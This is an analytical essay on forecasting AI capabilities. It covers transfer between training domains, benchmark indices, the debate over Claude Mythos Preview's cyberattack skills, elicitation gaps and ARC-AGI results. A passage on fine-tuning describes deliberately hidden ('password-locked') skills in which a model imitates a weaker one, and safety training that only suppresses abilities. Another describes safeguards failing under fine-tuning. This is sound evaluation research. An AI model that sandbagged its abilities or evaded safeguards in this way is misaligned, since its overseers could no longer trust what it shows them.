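Sometimes a task needs a skill the model was not trained on, and the model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. Forecasters worry about this because a dangerous capability could emerge without anyone planning it. For example, a developer might train a model to repair software and find that it has also become good at attacking software.

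For that to happen, training on one kind of task, X, has to raise the model's ability at another kind, Y, that was absent from its training. The experiment that would show this is simple. Researchers take a model, train one copy of it on X, and test both copies on Y:

transfer from X to Y = s_Y(with X) − s_Y(without X)

Here s_Y is the success rate on Y. The result can be negative, since new training can damage old skills. A careful experimenter would also train a third copy on an equal amount of unrelated material, because almost any fine-tuning can teach a model to give its answers in the expected form. If the third copy improves as much as the first, the improvement did not come from the content of X.

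Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on a frontier model. They would need a version saved just before the training on X, the developer's training software and a lot of computing power. They would also have to know that Y was absent from earlier training, which they can't check because developers keep the data secret. Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a poor substitute, because the two usually differ in size, data and training method all at once.

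An older substitute is to change the rules of a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on tasks such as adding numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The models usually did better than chance but clearly worse than on the ordinary versions. They had therefore learned something more general than the familiar answers, though much of their skill was tied to the familiar rules. Such a test can't show which training produced the skill that carried over.

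### What controlled experiments have found

Researchers can run the full experiment on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Several researchers have used this experiment to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked answers.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The model trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained on compass directions and was tested on instructions such as "left" and "slightly right". With text input, reinforcement learning raised the card game score under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0%, and the share of correct navigation steps from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised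 fine-tuning lowered the same two figures to 3.4% and 1.3%.

A navigation score of 1.3% is worse than guessing, so the fine-tuned model probably kept answering in compass directions. That is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could still navigate. The new rules were also close to the old ones, and changing a king's value to 13 does not create a new domain. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* is therefore good evidence about near transfer only. Even for near transfer, the training method may matter less than the title suggests, since *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the data used for supervised fine-tuning.

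Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied transfer between less similar domains. They first tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other fields. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems using each method.

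| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on everything, including programming, which was not part of this round of training. The supervised copy got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

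The planning score needs a closer look. It rose by more than 50 points under both methods, and it is hard to believe that mathematics problems taught the model that much about planning. More likely, the untrained model had some of the skill but did not give usable answers. This affects the summary figure that Huan and colleagues use, a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

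The index of about 80 reported for the reinforcement-learning copy on the other reasoning tests overstates how much of the gain carried over. It includes a planning test where the low starting score of 10.7 makes the relative gain look very large. Without that test, the index is about 15. In percentage points, the copy gained 26 on mathematics and an average of 9.5 on science, programming and health-care exams, so a bit more than a third of the original gain still transferred.

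Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) report one of the more pessimistic results in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models learned to write out their steps while applying two operations to strings of letters: replacing each letter with another and shifting the letters' positions. They got 100% right on familiar sequences of operations, 0.01% on new combinations of familiar operations, and 0% when an operation was new. Sometimes the written reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong. However, the models quickly learned the missing kind of example when it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training.

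Zhao and colleagues back this up with a theorem. For error rates between 0 and 1, it says that with high probability

error on Q ≤ error in training + 2Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

where Δ measures how much Q differs from the training distribution P, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they don't overlap. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least 1, and every model satisfies the inequality whatever it does. So the theorem promises success close to the training distribution but does not predict failure far from it. Anyone who wants to forecast that a model cannot do something unfamiliar has to get that from the experiments, and these models had seen nothing but letter puzzles. They had no other knowledge to transfer. A model that has read much of the internet does.

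### Which training transfers best

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to mapping how skill transfers between domains. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model on one of six domains at a time (mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science) and tested it on the others. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 percentage points. The same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the worst sources of transfer overall.

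Their explanation of why some domains help each other uses the gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters. Let g_X and g_Y be the gradients for two domains, L_Y the model's loss on Y, θ its parameters and η the size of the step. After one small step of training on X,

L_Y(θ − η·g_X) ≈ L_Y(θ) − η·(g_X · g_Y)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step on X also lowers the loss on Y. If they are at right angles, nothing transfers, and if they point in opposite directions, the step raises the loss on Y. Yang and colleagues measured this alignment during training and trained more on the domains that helped the others, which raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that only tracked where the model was learning fastest. A developer could use the same measurement to check whether training a model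 to repair software also makes it better at attacking software. Outsiders can't do this on a closed model because they don't have access to its gradients.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite about mathematics. Training on mathematics transferred best and helped every other domain, while training on database queries did nothing for mathematics or made it worse. Its figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies rather than measured ones, and the models and domains also differed. Still, if results conflict on whether even the most studied domain transfers well, a forecaster can't take a rate of transfer from one experiment and apply it to frontier models and cyberattacks.

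Improvement in an untrained domain may reflect a skill the model already had. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, gained nearly as much in mathematics as models trained on mathematics itself. If almost any training will produce such gains, it is probably drawing out a skill the model acquired in pretraining. An increase in s_Y then shows that earlier tests had underestimated the model. The risk to a vulnerable network is the same wherever the skill came from, but the source matters to forecasters because a hidden skill can surface suddenly, with little training, and stops improving once it has been fully drawn out.

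### The common factor across benchmarks

Outsiders can't run the training experiment on frontier models, so many look at benchmark scores instead. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation between models. A single combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, working through tasks with tools, from its scores on simpler tests and the results of much weaker models. Programming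 skill contributed most to the prediction.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* goes further and gives each model m a single capability number C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI.

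A forecaster can use such an index to estimate how a model will do on a test that nobody has run, but the index doesn't show that skill transfers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that are good at everything.

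A small calculation shows how easily the contingent world can look like the deep one. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both at the same steady rate. A model's level in each skill is its release date t plus an independent random error, with a standard deviation of half a year's progress. The correlation between the two skills is then

Var(t) / (Var(t) + 0.25)

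This gives a correlation of 0.84 for models released evenly over four years, but only 0.08 for models released within the same six months. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that wide ranges of release dates raise such figures. Correlations of this size could therefore well arise without any transfer.

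The variation that the general component doesn't explain is more informative. Epoch AI found a second component there, though it was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a programming benchmark and several Claude models fell short of theirs on one that involved images. Anthropic is known for concentrating on programming agents. If that work had raised one deep ability, the company's models should have improved just as much at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and a stronger conclusion is hard to justify.

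Better evidence would come from a skill that no developer has a reason to train. If models released around the same time rank in much the same order on it as on the general index, something general must be producing the skill. If the two rankings are uncorrelated, the index mostly reflects what developers trained for. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* tests such a skill by asking models to find the single best move in positions from an unnamed game. Epoch AI also withholds the prompts and example positions so that developers can't prepare. Even so, nobody outside the companies can be sure that the game wasn't in the training data.

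Researchers can also control for differences in prior training by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them, as *Training on the Test Task* (2024) does. After this fine-tuning, abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly largely stopped doing so, which suggests that some models had trained more on that kind of task. If a gap between two models remains, such a difference in training is a less likely explanation for it. Researchers can't use this method on many of the strongest models because they aren't permitted to fine-tune them.

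For forecasting, the two worlds differ most on dangerous abilities that nobody is working towards. As long as developers care about cybersecurity, a general index will predict scores on a cyber benchmark in either world. If every developer avoids training an ability, the index will predict it only in the deep world.

### Where did Mythos Preview's cyber skill come from?

The best-known dispute about transfer in a frontier model concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which broke AISI's trend in the spring of 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's account that April in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that the company had not "explicitly" trained the model for its cybersecurity abilities, which had followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They argued that the same improvements made the model better at both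 patching and exploiting flaws.

Mythos Preview performed far better than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst failure they could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

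An outside AI researcher soon offered a different explanation, while stressing that it was speculation without inside information. The researcher suggested that Mythos Preview was probably the first model Anthropic had seriously trained on cyberattacks using reinforcement learning. Cyberattacks suit this method almost perfectly because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic also already had the software environments it used to train programming agents, and cyber tests from its safety work. The model's scores rose most in cybersecurity, a good deal in software engineering and less elsewhere, as one would expect if a larger model brought modest gains across the board and targeted practice accounted for the remaining gains.

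#### How far apart the two accounts are

The word "explicitly" means both sides could be partly right. Anthropic said that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the previous autumn, a small research team had worked on making Claude better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated defences. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Mythos Preview had similar training, Anthropic would not have trained it to build attacks, but the model would have had a lot of practice at closely related tasks, and its skill would have had to transfer only a short distance.

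Mythos Preview found flaws nobody knew about, so it could not have remembered them, as Carlini and colleagues say. But a model that had practised on thousands of other programs would also find new flaws, so these discoveries don't show whether its skill carries over to domains it was not trained on.

#### What the scores suggest

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI could not tell how much discovery, the ability to find flaws, had changed. Companies reported a much larger number of serious flaws after they got access to Mythos Preview, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. The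 maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

This pattern fits Anthropic's account slightly poorly. If the company had kept to its earlier policy of training models to find flaws but not to exploit them, one might expect discovery to improve more than exploitation. But earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so discovery had less room to improve.

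Building an attack also takes a chain of steps. If there are 20 independent steps of equal difficulty, raising the success rate per step from 79% to 97% raises the chance of finishing from 1% to 50%. The jump in the Firefox test could therefore have happened without any new training on attacks, but errors per step would have had to fall to about a sixth of what they were, which would be a remarkable general improvement for one generation of models.

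The gains were broad in Anthropic's later tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. With two hours per flaw and the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview improved on all three kinds of target. It was also the only model to exploit every flaw in a separate set of 12 in smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), all reported after the models' training data ended. Its simulated thefts came to $35 million, about 75% more than the next model's.

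Gains across such different targets count against narrow practice on one kind of software. They are compatible with broad practice, and a company that trained on cyberattacks at all would probably use a wide range of targets. Epoch AI's seven months are also a lead over the trend in time. To test the two accounts, one would want to know how far ahead the model was on general capability:

excess cyber lead = lead in cyber − lead in general capability

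If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in general as well as in cyber, its cyber lead needs no separate explanation. A much larger lead in cyber than in general would suggest practice on cyber tasks, though it could also mean that cyber scores rise more steeply than others for the same improvement.

Some security practice probably contributed, because Anthropic had already trained one model that way and the method works well on such tasks. No public evidence shows that the company trained Mythos Preview to carry out attacks, and its staff would know whether it did. Anthropic could settle the question by training a smaller model twice, once with security tasks and once without any, and publishing both sets of exploit scores.

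#### What each account predicts

| | General gains produced the skill | Direct practice produced the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Any model equally good at code, reasoning and autonomy will have it, whether or not its developer wants it to | Developers that build attack-practice tasks will have it, and others will lag behind their own programming scores |
| Open-weight models | They get it when they reach the same general level | They can get it earlier, once someone trains an existing model on such tasks |
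| The next surprise | An ability that draws on code, reasoning and autonomy, possibly one that nobody tests | An ability that a program can check cheaply and that developers have begun to practise |
| Leaving attacks out of training | Does little to prevent it | Delays it |

The accounts give similar dates. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models of this level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. The outside researcher thought open-weight models could probably reach that level within a year, given similar training. If an open-weight model does so in early 2027, both will have been right about the date, and it will be more useful to test how good that model is at everything else.

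OpenAI's Astra later overtook Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Astra's greater general ability could explain this result, but so could training on cyber tasks, which OpenAI may have done.

*CyberBinGym* (2026) tests agents on 100 real software flaws, giving them the program before and after the flaw was repaired but no description of what was wrong. OpenAI's Codex identified and triggered the flaw in 88% of cases, Claude in 85%, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi in 64%. Codex then produced a working attack in 20% of cases, Claude in 6% and Kimi in none. Some of the flaws may not allow an attack, but on the 22 that at least one agent exploited, Claude got no further than crashing the program on 13 and Kimi on 17.

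Codex and Claude were almost equally good at finding the flaws, yet one exploited more than three times as many as the other, so exploitation evidently doesn't follow from discovery at a fixed rate. This fits the practice account a little better, although differences in the agents' safeguards or in how long they kept trying could have the same effect. Kimi's result is harder to interpret because it was weaker at both stages. It still found 64% of the flaws, which gives forecasters a reason not to be reassured that it exploited none. If the practice account is right, someone could train it to exploit them.

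### The view that skill comes from practice

Some people think direct practice explains far more than just Mythos Preview's skills. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view, in arguing that automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything.

Reed argues that models become good at what they get to practise, which is why their abilities are so uneven. Companies that sell training environments describe an engineer spending a week on one environment to correct one failure in a frontier model. Reed doubts anyone would pay for that if skill transferred freely. Most tasks also offer little to practise on. For example, the internet contains a lot of writing about negotiation, but very few records of the steps negotiators took and how each one turned out. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work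 itself. Reed also gives the example of Claude, which can write well about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't much good at playing it.

Reed also answers some objections. Learning more from each example still requires examples. Simulated practice doesn't help if nobody can tell whether the simulation rewards the right thing, and some information, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until the product is on sale. Even a model that learns on the job needs a varied set of real problems on which its designers can test their learning method.

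The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that language models generalize poorly and that AI companies will have to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data. Ho now sells such data, so he has a financial interest in this prediction. Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues, though he is only about 40% confident, that recent models are becoming more specialized, improving at programming and mathematics while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or decline.

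The inference from spending is the weakest part of the case. Even if half of the skill on a valuable task came from transfer, developers would still pay for practice to get the other half. Epoch AI concedes the same point about its own contingent world, and adds that early language models beat many specialized systems after training on little more than uncurated web text. The controlled experiments also found some transfer to unpractised domains, even in small models. Yang and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six domains beat training on any one of them, even when the test was in that one domain. If the amounts of training were comparable, the other domains must have helped. A commenter on Reed's essay suggested that generalization may improve in sudden steps once training passes some threshold, in which case the unevenness of today's models would be little evidence about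 later ones.

Much of this disagreement is about speed, and the practice view is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities than it sounds. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can add to training, as long as they can pay for it. A forecaster who accepts the practice view therefore has to predict what developers will train on. Cyberattacks are a likely candidate, since a model can practise them inside a data centre and a program can score the results. Hands-on laboratory work is much less likely, because few records show what a skilled person did at each step and what would have happened if they had acted differently. That is a decent reason to expect slower progress in practical biology, but only while such records stay scarce. One of Ho's first two products is data on everyday laboratory work, including cases where researchers send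 a model photographs of their experiments and ask it to evaluate them.

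## Allowing for what a model can learn from a few examples

A model that has never practised a task, and gets little help from related training, will usually fail the first time someone tests it. The same model may pass a week later if someone adds examples to the prompt, gives it a manual or better tools, or fine-tunes it briefly. The difference between the score that testers measured and the score that the best available method would bring out is the elicitation gap:

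elicitation gap = (highest s(r) over all routes r) − s(route tested)

As before, s(r) is the success rate by route r. The gap mainly casts doubt on claims that a model cannot do something, because testers have a few weeks and try a few routes, while people who download an open-weight model can keep trying new ones for years.

A model can underperform on a test because the test doesn't bring out a skill it has, or because it lacks the skill but can learn it quickly. A handful of examples may be enough to bring out an existing skill, but learning a new one can take far more data because the data has to supply the information the model is missing.

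### Examples in the prompt

The easiest way to help a model is to show it some solved examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made this method famous. GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 34% of the time with no examples, 66% with one, and 80% with a few dozen. Researchers call this kind of improvement in-context learning.

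According to one explanation, from Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), the examples help the model work out which of the many tasks it met in pretraining the user wants:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) · P(examples | task)

Suppose the odds against the right task start at 1,000 to 1, and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. The odds are even after three examples and 100 to 1 in favour after five. But if pretraining gave the task zero probability, no number of examples will raise it.

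Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found support for the view that examples only reveal what a model already knows. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, scores on classification tasks barely fell, so the examples must have conveyed mainly the topic and the format. Larger models seem to learn more from examples. When Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, large models followed the reversed labels, while small ones mostly ignored them. A forecaster should therefore be wary of assuming that frontier models learn nothing new from examples.

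### A manual to read

Models can now take in whole books, so a user can supply information that was missing from training. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. They gave models parts of a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. On a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, the best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the entire book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

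Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated a grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement in models' translation came from the examples. The improvement had earlier looked like evidence that models had learned a language from a description of its grammar. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

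If this holds for technical manuals, a forecaster should check whether the available documents contain worked examples or only general descriptions. But the models in these experiments are old, and a newer one that can reason at length and test its ideas may learn more from an explanation.

### Training during the test

A model can also change its parameters during the test by training on the examples in the question. Researchers have tried this mostly on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

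Three pairs are very little to train on, but a program can turn them into many practice puzzles. It hides each pair in turn for the model to predict from the other two, which gives three puzzles. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used this method to reach 53% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter model. On some sets of puzzles, accuracy was up to six times that of the same model without the extra training.

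Some systems start with no pretraining. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time, solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that trains from scratch on the examples from all the puzzles at once, taking an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2. So a system can learn simple rules from very few examples without broad knowledge, but these systems have solved few of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

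### ARC-AGI as a test of learning

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first version but makes the rules harder, often by combining several. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive. As Chollet (2026) describes it, the system has to explore a turn-based game without instructions, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
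|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | Infer a harder rule from a few pairs | Learn a game by playing it |
| People | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | At least two people solved every task | People can solve every game |
| An early AI result | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | Below 1% (March 2026) |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

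The human results for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the latest scores come from ARC Prize's results table. On the first version, models took four years to get from 0% to 5%, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The higher score cost about $4,500 per puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 did about as well for $12 per puzzle.

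Scores on the third version rose much faster. At the start of May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that gave it a better memory. A forecaster who concluded in May that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games would have been proved wrong by September.

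Part of the early failure came from the test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output and without further training or any hints. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they are available to everyone and the tester states them along with the cost.

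ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and its 99.9% run about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. With the better memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

Newer models' scores still depend on the set-up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% in the standard set-up and 97.5% with its provider's memory features, while GPT-6.2 Astra's score rises from 70.3% to 100%. NVIDIA (2026) built an agent system in which Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, though the model's official score of 30% was on different games.

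Weaker models gain from good software too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open-weight model on one graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, and did not train on the test games. One of the two submissions Frieder selected used a model with extra reinforcement learning, so the software may not account for the whole score.

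These scores show that current systems can work out a new game from little experience of it, but not how much they had practiced on similar games before. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and the winners of the 2025 contest used hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. With enough practice of this kind, learning a new puzzle becomes in-distribution generalization. Astra's low number of actions is therefore compatible with models learning far more slowly than people when all their training is counted. It is also weak evidence about learning in fields such as laboratory work, where practice is much scarcer.

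### Fine-tuning on a small data set

Fine-tuning is harder than prompting because someone has to collect examples and have access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service. But it can bring out more of a model's skills, partly because safety training may leave dangerous ones in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the argument that such training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a skill without removing it.

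Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured how easily fine-tuning recovers a hidden skill. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill fully without the password, and it sometimes unlocked skills hidden behind other passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often also worked.

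If a model still fails after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, that is therefore much better evidence that it cannot do the task than a failure with prompts alone. But the researchers had hidden these skills artificially, and a skill hidden another way may be harder to recover. Fine-tuning may also be unreliable if nobody can write good demonstrations, which is likely once models surpass the best people at a task.

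OpenAI tried to measure the gap directly before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology and with hacking competitions for cybersecurity. In both fields it still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold. This supports a "cannot" claim better than an ordinary test would, because the testers had a frontier developer's expertise and worked hard to prove the claim wrong. But the result only covers the training methods and tools of 2025, and anyone can combine the same model with tools released later.

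### When the knowledge is missing

Fine-tuning should be much less effective if the model never learned the relevant facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without material on hazardous biology. The stronger of its two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

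They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the alternative safeguards they tested but did not affect the filtered models.

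The 300 million tokens used for fine-tuning are far more than the few demonstrations that unlocked a password-locked model, but only about 0.06% of these models' original training data. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A well-funded group could do much more, and the experiment doesn't show how much would be enough.

The filtered models did much better when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without help but trivial after reading a short passage. Given the passage, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the passage. But no combination of defences held up when models were both fine-tuned and given the passage.

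Answering an easy question about a passage takes far less ability than carrying out dangerous work, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could find the same text without the model. So filtering still has some value where the information is hard to find, or where using it takes background knowledge that won't fit in a prompt. All the tests used questions about facts, and passing them would not show that a model is a competent biologist. The models were also small, so the results don't show how a frontier model would behave. It might reconstruct missing facts from related ones the filter left in.

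Later work discusses the limits of filtering training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats the warning that a model without dangerous knowledge may acquire it through online search. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents and removing the whole document discards good data. It also notes that an early language model learned some basic French although its training data seemed to contain none. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a model lacks knowledge of a subject because its developer says it filtered that subject out. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

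### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a current model can also give a hint of what later, stronger models will do with an ordinary prompt and no fine-tuning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks on which small models score at chance and larger ones suddenly improve. After fine-tuning on the task, the improvement began in weaker models, and with more examples it began in still weaker ones.

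They described a model's score by its pretraining loss L:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is how fast the score rises afterwards, and E is the loss at which it begins to rise. Models with a loss above E are still guessing. Fine-tuning on D examples raises E, so that models with a higher loss can succeed:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned partly trained 3-billion-parameter models on data sets of different sizes and fitted k, α and C. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which an untuned model should begin to improve. The smallest data sets that still had an effect, often a few hundred examples, were particularly informative.

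The predictions were close on all four tasks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. For general knowledge and mathematics, models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the improvement were enough to predict it. For common sense and grammar, the prediction required models trained with about half that compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, predicting from a quarter of the compute would give about seven months' warning, and predicting from half would give less than four.

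Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, where Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They used fine-tuned versions of these models to predict that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They had no such model to check the prediction against.

To forecast dangerous capabilities, the method would also need hundreds of solved examples, which may be scarce or too hazardous to collect. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, and for models trained in substantially different ways. Reinforcement learning is one such difference, and pretraining loss does not reflect it.

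A forecaster can still use the basic idea without the formula. If a fine-tuned model passes a test that untuned models fail, the forecaster should expect a later model to pass without fine-tuning, perhaps soon. If the fine-tuned model also fails, that is some reason to expect a longer wait, provided the fine-tuning examples were good.

### A margin for "cannot" claims

Testers can't try every route, so a "cannot" claim needs a margin. A simple rule is to multiply the odds of success by the largest improvement that anyone has achieved with better elicitation on a comparable model and task:

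odds of success at the ceiling = g × measured odds, where odds = s / (1 − s)

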